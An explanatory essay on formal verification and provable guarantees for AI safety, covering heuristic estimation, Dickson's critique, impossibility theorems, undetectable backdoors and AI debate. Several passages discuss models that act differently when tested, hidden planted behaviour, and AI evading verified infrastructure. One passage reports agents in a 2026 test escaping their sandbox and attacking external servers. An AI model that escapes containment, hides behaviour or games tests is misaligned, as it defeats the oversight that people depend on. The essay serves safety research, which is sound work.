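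The theorem that Wu and colleagues proved also covers only their estimator's average error over random networks, so the estimate could still be badly wrong for a particular network. A developer cares about one particular network, whose weights training has selected for looking good. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid something in this way, studying the finished network would not reveal it. ARC's answer is to track the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

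ARC accepts these losses partly because it doesn't expect proofs to be available. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, gives an example from number theory. Suppose someone wants to know whether numbers up to about a billion more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. A natural estimate treats each number as an independent coin toss and predicts that the two groups are almost equal in size. A 19th-century mathematician could not have proved the assumptions behind that estimate, but could still have used it.

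The overview also argues that when a heuristic estimate fails, there is a structural reason, which the estimator can take into account once someone points it out. ARC calls this belief the no-coincidence principle. It is plausible, and it gives researchers a way to improve their estimates. But someone has to notice the failure first, and if the estimate was of the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the first sign that it was wrong might be the catastrophe itself.

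It is fairer to compare heuristic estimates with sampling, which also rests on an assumption. Sampling assumes that untested inputs are like the tested ones, which is false if a model recognises tests and behaves differently during them. A heuristic estimate assumes instead that the many simple parts of the network aren't correlated in ways the estimate leaves out, which is probably harder for a deceptive model to exploit. ARC's method would improve on testing if it worked on trained networks, but it still wouldn't provide the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro ask for.

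### Who can supply the explanation?

Compact proofs and heuristic estimates both need an account of what a network has learned, and for large models nobody has a complete one. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to produce one. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that this had proven difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

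Lindsey says that, besides difficulty, Anthropic's reasons included recent misbehaviour by AI systems that someone has to investigate, and newer models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

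Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Even if this is right, compact proofs would need much more understanding, because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever remains unexplained. Gross and colleagues understood their tiny networks far better than anyone understands a frontier model, yet even the best of their shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy about 30 percentage points below the true one. Anthropic's team has stopped pursuing a complete account of how a model works as its main goal, which is bad news for compact proofs of large models because they depend on that kind of account.

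It applies less to ARC's programme, which doesn't need people to understand anything. ARC expects explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible, but only an algorithm needs to be able to use them. It would build each explanation during training, using up to as much computation as the training itself, which it considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. But it doesn't yet know how to build one. Its methods for random networks follow only the first few cumulants, whereas training can make particular higher ones important, and the explanation would have to identify those. ARC concedes in its contest announcement that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design even when the networks are tiny. It also admits in its overview that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a usable explanation, and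 that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

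## Can harm and the world be described exactly enough?

The easiest systems to verify so far have been small controllers, whose inputs have a definite physical meaning and whose unsafe states engineers can list. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about much broader questions, such as whether a new molecule is safe for people. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the goal as making harm impossible under the laws of physics.

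A proof that an AI won't cause harm needs exact descriptions of the world and of harm. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that nobody will have these soon for the threats that matter most. Omohundro and Nora Ammann both replied at length, Ammann in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

### Dickson's five limitations

Dickson first argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only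 to roughly 40%. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a verifier could use in place of the world, so Dickson expects guarantees only about rough approximations, and only over short periods.

The second limitation is complexity. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if human cells were that simple.

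Third, a simulation needs data about its starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need more than a billion terabytes.

Fourth, Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on such modelling problems, so AI that matches them may not be enough, and waiting for superintelligence would defeat the purpose. This is the weakest of the five points, because AI systems can work faster than people and in far greater numbers. But recent progress in machine-written proofs doesn't refute it, because Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems and was doubtful about the models and specifications that the theorems refer to.

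The last limitation is that, although anyone can check a proof about a DNA machine, it is much harder to check that the machine on the bench is the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or faulty transistor. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it at all. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. This would help, but people would then have to trust the hardware, so some physical inspection would still be needed.

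Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had misdescribed guaranteed safe AI, which allows a small, proved probability of failure rather than promising zero. Dickson answered that a weak bound on that probability is of little use against an attacker. This is right if the attacker can keep trying. A machine with a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen on each attempt has about a 63% chance of making one within 100 attempts. A bound of one in a billion would be very useful, but Dickson thinks even a weak bound would need a model nearly as detailed as a strong bound would.

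### What would a safe DNA synthesiser prove?

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters the user enters. It is a good test case because Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". The advocates have since described several rules a machine could enforce, and these rules need very different proofs.

| Rule | What the world model must describe | Harmless sequences it blocks | Harmful sequences it allows |
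|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse certain listed pathogens | The machine | Few | Anything missing from the list |
| Make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved | The machine | Everything the board hasn't approved | Anything the board approves by mistake |
| Refuse anything that could help a virus enter a human cell | How viral proteins interact with the surface of human cells | Some gene therapies and other medicines | Toxins, and other threats that work differently |
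| Make only sequences with a provably low risk of harm | How molecular structure relates to disease | Depends on the model | None above the accepted risk, if the model is right |

Dickson's argument is strongest against the last rule, which is one of the examples in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper. They also list the first rule as one of several easier tasks that would be valuable in the near term.

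In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro defends the second rule and says the 2023 paper didn't propose an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. The board would sign each approved sequence with a cryptographic key, and the machine would make only sequences with a valid signature. If someone tampered with the machine, it would erase its keys. The theorem would then be about signatures and hardware, and engineers could plausibly prove it without simulating cells.

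This proposal is much more practical than the one Dickson attacked, though Dickson's reading was fair. The 2023 paper also said that AI design tools would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", which is a claim about biology. An approved list leaves the biological judgement to the board, and nobody proves that the board is right. The list also slows research, because somebody has to approve each new sequence a laboratory wants, and there are about 10⁶⁰² possible sequences of 1,000 letters.

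Ammann defends the third rule, which is meant to keep some biology in the proof without simulating a body. A virus can't infect anyone without entering a human cell, so a checker would pair each protein that the virus's genes code for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surfaces, the checker would have to model 90,000 pairs, each in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.

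This answers Dickson's claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough. But the pairwise model has to be right about every pair, including those involving proteins no one has made, and Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The rule also blocks useful medicines that enter cells in similar ways. Ammann would eventually allow many of these sequences by first developing an antibody against each potentially dangerous protein, and would refuse only those for which none could be found.

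### Someone else's server

The same difficulty arises in software. One reader of Dickson's essay asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old server somewhere on the internet running MySQL, a widely used database system. Each request the program sends might be ordinary, and only a particular sequence of them might crash the server or corrupt its data.

Proving that a program withstands every possible input is hard, but it requires only the program's own code. To prove that the program never damages anything else, a verifier also needs a model of everything the program might reach. If the program can reach a MySQL server, for example, the model would have to include the server's code, and the verifier would have to search that code for bugs that MySQL's developers had missed. The verifier would have to do the same for every other system online.

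A more cautious model of the world doesn't help here. If the model allows an unknown server to do anything when it receives a message, only programs that send no messages will pass verification.

The practical solution is to verify the server. A proof that the server handles every sequence of requests correctly protects it from all programs, including malicious ones that would never come with their own proof. Omohundro similarly recommends designing important systems so that "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria", such as keeping a cryptographic key secret.

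### Designing systems for proof

Omohundro's main reply to Dickson is that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify and reject the rest, so they don't have to verify the world as they find it. For example, nobody can predict how long some search programs will take to find an answer. But an engineer can add a time limit and a safe default for when the search fails, and then prove that the system always responds in time. Omohundro thinks a system should be kept away from the public if no one can put a bound on its risk.

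Omohundro also disputes Dickson's view that physics gives only rough approximations over short periods. Physicists have a theory that agrees with experiments at energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers use simpler models of beams, fluids or circuits instead of calculating from that theory directly, and they know from theory and experiment when each model is accurate. The world has about five million bridges, many of them centuries old, and collapses are rare enough to make the news.

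Nor does a proof about a physical system always need a simulation. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, position x and speed v, and the spring has stiffness k, the total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Without friction, E never changes, and friction only reduces it. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, so the weight stays within √(2E/k) of the centre however long it moves. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and at most half a joule of energy, that distance is 10 centimetres. The proof needs only an upper limit on the energy, not the exact starting position or speed. This answers Dickson's third limitation well for systems that have a quantity like E.

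Many systems have no known description that is exact enough, and knowing the basic laws doesn't provide one. Physicists can't in practice work out how water freezes from the basic theory alone, and their approximations rely on experiments with real water. People and economies are even further from any basic theory.

Bridges are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because their designers wanted them to stand. An AI that wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule in the handbook but fails in a way the rules don't cover. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering practice isn't good enough against powerful adversaries, and argues that this is a reason to use proofs. But a proof that the design follows the handbook wouldn't stop this AI unless the handbook itself were safe against a hostile designer, and nobody has written such a handbook.

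Omohundro's approach also depends on how the "specified class" of attackers is defined. If attackers can only send messages over a network, a proof about software may be enough. If they can physically access the machine, the proof needs to model the hardware too. The proof doesn't cover attackers outside the class, and an AI might avoid protected systems altogether by building its own equipment somewhere hidden. Omohundro calls this problem "potentially huge" and expects the greatest danger to come before all AI runs on verified infrastructure.

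Within those limits the proposal is sound, and much of it doesn't depend on solving Dickson's hardest problems. But it is a plan for protecting computers, laboratories and power stations from AI, and it doesn't show that the AI itself is safe.

### Can a cautious model still be useful?

Ammann argues that a world model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. The power-grid example used the same idea by allowing any disturbance up to 0.05 Hz.

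This caution would make a self-driving car slow down to pass a pedestrian standing 1.5 metres from its path. At the earlier limit of 3 metres per second, the pedestrian could be in front of the car in half a second. Suppose the specification requires the car to be able to stop by then. If the car starts braking immediately at 6 metres per second squared, it can slow by 3 metres per second in that time, so it can't pass at more than about 11 kilometres per hour.

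If the model instead limits pedestrians to 1 metre per second, the car has 1.5 seconds and can drive at 32 kilometres per hour. This makes the car more useful, but its guarantee fails whenever someone runs into the road. The slower car's guarantee can fail too, because many people can run faster than 3 metres per second. Raising the limit to 6 metres per second would slow the car to about 5 kilometres per hour, which is walking pace.

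The engineers can look for better information instead of a different limit. A fence along the road would remove most of the possible movements, and the car could go faster just as safely. Railways and factories already control their surroundings this way. Cautious models are most useful where people can narrow the possibilities by physical design, or where the science is good enough to rule many of them out.

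Cautious models are least useful for conversation. No one has a reliable limit on how a person might react to a message, so a cautious model of the reader would have to include readers who do something terrible after almost any sentence. As with the unknown server, the system could pass only by saying nothing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, doubts that anyone can find models that are both cautious enough to be true and narrow enough to prove anything important. The grid and car examples suggest that this is too pessimistic for simple physical systems, but it seems right for a general-purpose chatbot.

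Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if sufficiently accurate models of the world were possible. But a model that is accurate enough for an attack may not be accurate enough for a safety proof. An attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the specification is meant to rule out. People may also be unable to read or check the AI's own model.

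### The ceiling that assumptions impose

However cautious a model of the world is, it may still be wrong. Even people who are very worried about superintelligence can reject proof as the standard for this reason. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a proof might not apply to what an AI actually does, because we might be wrong about how the world works.

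Littlewood and Strigini's cautious rule was to count a system as failed whenever an assumption is false. A short calculation turns that rule into a limit on the risk. Let H mean that the system causes harm, and let A mean that all the assumptions hold, so that the world model includes the real world and the specification rules out everything that people would count as harm. Harm can happen with A true or with A false, so

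P(H) = P(A) × P(H given A) + P(not A) × P(H given not A)

No probability is greater than 1. Replacing P(A) and P(H given not A) with 1 therefore can't make the right-hand side smaller, and

**P(H) ≤ P(H given A) + P(not A)**

The proof limits only the first term. If it shows that the probability of harm is at most 1 in a billion, and there is a 1% chance that the model or specification is wrong, the overall limit is 1.0000001%. A proof a thousand times stronger would barely change that limit, while halving the chance that the model or specification is wrong would roughly halve it.

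The 1% is an upper limit, not a prediction, because a system can be harmless even when its model is wrong. If a wrong assumption led to harm only once in a thousand cases, the risk would be about 1 in 100,000. But that is still 10,000 times the proved figure, and the once-in-a-thousand rate would need separate evidence.

A monitor and a backup controller can lower that number by catching a failed assumption before it does damage, but attackers raise it by looking for assumptions they can break. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until nearby cells change their contents. The proofs relied on memory keeping what a program stores in it, which is almost always true in ordinary use, but an attacker can deliberately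 make it false.

The risks from separate assumptions also add up. The chance that at least one assumption is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, so a hundred assumptions that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false can use up the whole 1%. Supporting Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million this way would require each of the hundred to have at most about a 1 in 10 billion chance of being false.

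Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires writing them down. This is an advantage, because outsiders can look for mistakes and engineers can monitor the riskiest assumptions. But writing assumptions down doesn't make them more likely to be true. A developer who has proved a one-in-a-billion bound should report it together with the evidence for the model, because we can learn little about the risk to the public from the bound alone.

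### Which specifications can people write?

A verified program is "correct" only in the sense that it matches its specification, as Computer Things explains. A safety specification therefore has to cover every kind of harm people care about.

For many systems, engineers routinely write specifications that do this, such as those that keep a robot from hitting things, a drone inside a safe region or a medical device within its limits. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add the example of AI chips that work only in a certain place or stop working after a certain date. All of these specifications concern quantities that a device can measure or records that it can check. They can still fail to prevent harm, since a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, but people can at least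 agree on whether the system met the specification.

"Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. The same dose of a medicine may cure one patient and kill another whose kidney disease the chatbot doesn't know about. A specification about outcomes would need a world model that covered the patient, the disease and whether the patient follows the advice.

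The specification could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful. Verification wouldn't require facts about the patient's kidneys, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the model's weights or internal activity, and nobody has one good enough for a proof. The rule would also allow harm through honest mistakes.

Even with perfect knowledge of the patient, people would disagree about some cases. A surgeon who amputates an infected leg leaves the patient worse off than before the operation but better off than without it. To count this as help, the specification has to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm that make such comparisons, but someone still has to choose the alternative to compare against. For example, a doctor who offers a mediocre treatment could be compared with one who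 offers nothing or with one who offers the best treatment available.

"Deceive" has similar problems. A rule that every statement must be true would forbid fiction and honest mistakes but permit a genuine photograph with its context removed, which is one of Dickson's examples of misinformation. A better definition might be trying to make someone believe something that the speaker thinks is false, but that depends on the AI's beliefs and intentions and on the listener's beliefs.

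The usual substitute for an exact definition of harm is a proxy, something measurable that normally goes along with harm, such as a low rating from a panel of doctors. Proxies often stop working when a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a proxy agrees with people's real judgement on 99.99% of possible answers. If an AI considers a million answers, the two will disagree on about 100. An AI that picks at random will rarely choose one of those. But if harmful answers that pass the proxy also score best on the AI's task, a powerful search will tend to find them. More capable AIs therefore need more accurate proxies, and they are also the AIs that people most want to restrict.

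AI can help people write specifications by looking for cases where two drafts conflict, or for surprising consequences of a draft. This should help most when people can recognise a bad case on sight, but it won't settle disagreements about what harm is. Machine-written specifications also contain errors.

Ammann proposes a less ambitious specification that lists some states the system must never enter, instead of defining everything people value. The list can be stricter than necessary. Ammann thinks this suits power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, but accepts that it probably won't produce a safe chatbot, because language is too open-ended. Under this approach, a frontier model could design a controller for the power grid, but it couldn't freely discuss the design with the grid's engineers.

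## Do impossibility theorems rule out verified safety?

Some computer scientists argue that verification would fail even if someone could describe harm and the world exactly, because no program can predict what every other program will do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence, and that formal verification can't help.

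### From halting to harm

Turing's theorem concerns whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops. The speed limiter halts after one comparison, and a program that counts upwards forever never halts. For many other programs, nobody knows. No program can get the answer right in every case, and the modern form of the proof is short:

1. Suppose a program H takes any program's code and an input, and always returns the correct answer, "halts" or "runs forever".
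2. Write a program D that takes a program's code and uses H to find out what that program does when its input is its own code. D then does the opposite. It loops forever if H returns "halts", and stops if H returns "runs forever".
3. Run D on its own code. If H returns "halts", D runs forever. If H returns "runs forever", D halts. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

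1. Suppose a safety checker takes any agent's code and always correctly returns "harmful" or "safe".
2. Take any program P. Build an agent that runs P in isolation, where P can't affect anything, and then performs a harmful action.
3. This agent does harm if P halts, and never does harm if P runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the agent would therefore reveal whether P halts. Since this works for every P, the checker can't exist.

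Such agents can be short and easy to read. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The agent is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the agent would pass any practical test.

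In 1953 Henry Rice proved a more general theorem about properties of the function a program computes (which outputs it gives for which inputs). If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never outputs a recipe for nerve gas" is such a property, but "is under 100 lines long" isn't, because it concerns the program's text.

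Rice's theorem doesn't cover everything people want from an AI. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that escaping from a sandbox is something that happens during a run, not a property of the function the program computes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem therefore can't settle in general whether traits such as "contained" or "moral" are decidable. This is a fair objection to citing Rice for every trait, but it doesn't make a perfect safety checker possible. The argument about running P first works directly for any harmful action, provided that running P neither causes harm nor prevents the harm that follows. A deadline breaks that condition, because if "safe" means no harm within an hour, P may use up the hour before the harmful action begins.

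### What the argument leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. *On Controllability of AI* notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies only to checking arbitrary programs. Kang and Kim compare this with mathematics, where no procedure can decide which statements have proofs, yet mathematicians still prove theorems. The grid controller's barrier function gave a safety proof for one particular system, covering every future second.

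Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, so nobody can restrict it to an easy class of programs. But a system that would obey a request to run a program P and then hurt someone is already unsafe, and a verifier can reject it without knowing whether P halts. A system can also run arbitrary programs within provable limits. Operating systems run arbitrary programs, and engineers have proved that the seL4 operating system kernel meets its specification.

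Some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given formal system, and better AI doesn't remove this limit. Kang and Kim prove that if an AI proposes proofs, a checker tests them and a fixed rule decides when to give up, the combination must give up on infinitely many provable statements. A better AI still finds more proofs before giving up, which is all that advocates of verified safety need from it.

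Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. A network with fixed weights does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so if the software limits the number of tokens, someone could in principle check every input. This would usually take far too long. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, but at 32 bits each there are about 10⁴⁸ combinations, and checking a billion a second would take more than 10³¹ years. The best verifier in the 2026 competition still proved or disproved every property it was given for those networks, by using bounds instead of trying inputs one at a time.

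Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about whether a program does harm within T steps must run for roughly T steps on at least one program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps, the verdict is wrong. In the worst case, checking a program in advance without error therefore takes about as long as running it in a sandbox. A faster checker that is never wrong must sometimes return "unknown".

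A gatekeeper can reject any program it can't prove safe. The hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would refuse any code that arrived without a proof. Linux already has a component, the eBPF verifier, that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. Such a gatekeeper rejects some safe programs, but the halting argument doesn't apply to it because it doesn't have to recognise them all.

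A sandbox does have to control every route by which a program can act. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped from their sandbox through its package registry, the only part that could reach the internet. Roughly 700 agents went on to attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Turing's theorem didn't prevent anyone from trying to prove that the sandbox had no way out. OpenAI had tested it, but Kang and Kim note that nobody had such a proof.

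### Theorems about AI from 2025 and 2026

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- **Accurate:** it never gives a wrong answer, though it may return "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- **Human-level:** it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

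An earlier version of the paper used "safe" for the first property and "AGI" for the last. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A judges whether programs always halt, and A itself always finishes. A program G runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A returns "halts", and otherwise halts. An accurate A can't return "halts", because G would then loop. So G halts. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G halts, which A can't do. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

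Allowing probabilities doesn't help. Suppose A always finishes and its stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. There is still a program that halts with probability at least 99%, but for which A always returns "don't know".

Accuracy in this sense differs from what Dalrymple and colleagues mean by safety. An accurate system could give flawless instructions for making a nerve agent, and sometimes misjudging a chess position would be enough to make a system inaccurate. The definition fits a verifier much better, because an accurate verifier is a sound one. The theorem then means that a sound, trusted verifier will fail to settle some program that a person can. Its designers could add the assumption that the old verifier is accurate, but someone could then write a new G about the new verifier. This matters to anyone who wants a verifier that never falls short of human reasoning,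 though a gatekeeper can simply reject G.

Hasan (2026) takes a different approach in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, using the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

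Hasan defines safety as one output satisfying a written policy on one input. Let x be a string that records the input, the output and the policy, and let its complexity be the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that no fixed, sound proof system can prove the statement "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n" once n is large enough. If it could, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and then print that x. The program would need to contain only the rules of proof and the number n, so it would be shorter than n, which contradicts the proved statement.

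Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity. That doesn't follow, because what can't be proved may be the complexity and not the compliance. Suppose the input is a million random digits, the output is a speed of 60, and the policy sets a maximum of 100. A verifier can prove compliance by comparing two numbers. It can't prove that the digits have no short description, but safety doesn't depend on that. Whenever a program can check the policy on a single case, the record of that check is a proof of compliance. Hasan recommends that every output carry its own proof, but many of those proofs couldn't exist if the conclusion were right.

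Pérez-Acle's theorem, from November 2026, comes closest to the advocates' plans because it concerns a gatekeeper that reads AI-written programs and decides which may run. A program is safe if it never performs a particular forbidden operation. A rulebook is a finite set of rules in which every approval needs a certificate that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. A rulebook can identify every unsafe program, however, because a record of the forbidden operation proves that it happened. For some other requirements, such as never letting output depend on a secret or eventually answering every request, no rulebook can identify all the violating programs or all the compliant ones.

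Given a sound rulebook, we can write a safe program that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't have such a certificate, because finding it would make the program unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program never performs the forbidden operation. In four trials, this program was only about 940 characters longer than the rulebook's checking code.

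Ordinary programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each one for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. These programs had at most 24 instructions and nobody had designed them to deceive, so the result offers little reassurance about code from a hostile AI. But it suggests that the theorem will seldom hinder an honest programmer.

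Pérez-Acle acknowledges that a forbidden operation is not a model of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly to mean the most important requirements on a system's behaviour, judged against a world model. They also accept a small proved probability of failure. The larger difference is that they don't need a rulebook that approves every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. For a power company, the list might contain only small controllers with valid barrier certificates.

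### Hidden behaviour in a finished model

A 2022 result is more troubling for anyone who hopes to verify neural networks after training. Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant hidden behaviour in a model that no feasible amount of computing can detect without a secret key. For some simple types of network, this is true even for someone who has all the weights.

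Suppose a fast verifier certifies that finished networks of this type contain no planted behaviour. If it is sound, it never certifies a network that has been tampered with. If it also certified even a modest share of the clean networks, its verdicts would help to distinguish clean networks from tampered ones, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore refuse nearly all the clean networks too. A gatekeeper following the usual rule of rejecting whatever lacks a proof would leave almost no networks of this type to use.

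The result concerns behaviour that someone plants deliberately, and it doesn't show that ordinary training hides behaviour this well. It also applies only to an inspector who starts from the finished model. An honest developer could keep a full record of the training for others to check, and ARC's plan to follow a network's structure as it forms would also draw on more than the finished model. A gatekeeper that checks each output doesn't need to find the hidden behaviour if its specification rules out the harm the behaviour would cause.

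### Building from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the halting argument and conclude that developers should build safety into a system's design instead of checking for it in an arbitrary finished model. Developers would start with a few components proved to have the desired property and combine them only through operations proved to preserve it. Every system built this way would have the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

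Whether a program keeps a property of its components depends as much on the operations that combine them as on the components themselves. If two speed limiters each return at most 100, a program that returns the smaller of their outputs also returns at most 100, but a program that adds them can return 200. Halting is one of the easier properties to preserve, since each layer of a network halts and so does any finite stack of layers.

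Once a system is certain to halt, a separate program, which Melo and colleagues call a judge, can check its output. If the judge rejects the output, the software substitutes a default that the judge accepts, so the combined system always produces an acceptable output, whatever the network does. This is harder to do for an agent, which runs a model in a loop. The loop may never end, and a judge that checks each response separately may accept a hundred steps that together do harm.

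Melo and colleagues would add a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward that shrinks as the system keeps running, until the penalty for continuing exceeds anything it could gain. Unlike a counter in ordinary code, this reward guarantees a stop only if the AI actually pursues it, which a verifier would have to establish.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that a finite design helps only with one fixed system at one moment. No algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether the next version will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped evolving. But developers can avoid having to predict every possible rewrite by treating each new version as a new program and keeping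 the old one running until they have a proof for the new one. This would delay or block some safe improvements, and it would work only if the system couldn't bypass the check.

Melo and colleagues are clear that halting makes a system's safety decidable but doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. They expect writing the judge to be the main difficulty in practice. The judge for a speed command is a single comparison, but a judge for open-ended advice would need an exact definition of harm, which nobody has.

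## How could debate between AI systems give a guarantee?

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, a person decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. Because a person does the judging, debate doesn't need an exact definition of harm. If honest argument wins, people can supervise systems that know far more than they do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute started its theoretical alignment work with debate. It is looking for asymptotic guarantees, which hold once a training process has "enough resources", including good human data, training time and network capacity. For debate, a theorem shows that optimal players of a certain game give correct answers. The theorem assumes optimal play, so developers need separate evidence that training has come close to it.

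The institute chose this approach because tests on current models may be too weak as evidence, and full formal verification may be too hard. It wants to establish honesty first because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan would hurt anyone. The institute considers honesty relatively easy to define precisely, but it still lists a formal definition among its open problems, and the theorems so far concern correct answers rather than honesty.

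### The original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with simple rules:

1. Two AI debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A human judge picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument out of a huge number. But if both debaters always choose their best reply, that line is good evidence about all the others, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about who is better.

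To see how far debate could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Alone, the program can answer only questions that can be solved in polynomial time. If an AI proposes solutions, the program can also handle problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. If two AIs argue for a number of rounds that grows polynomially with n, the program can settle any problem in the class PSPACE.

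PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Trying every possible game could take exponentially long, but a computer can go through the games one at a time and reuse the same memory.

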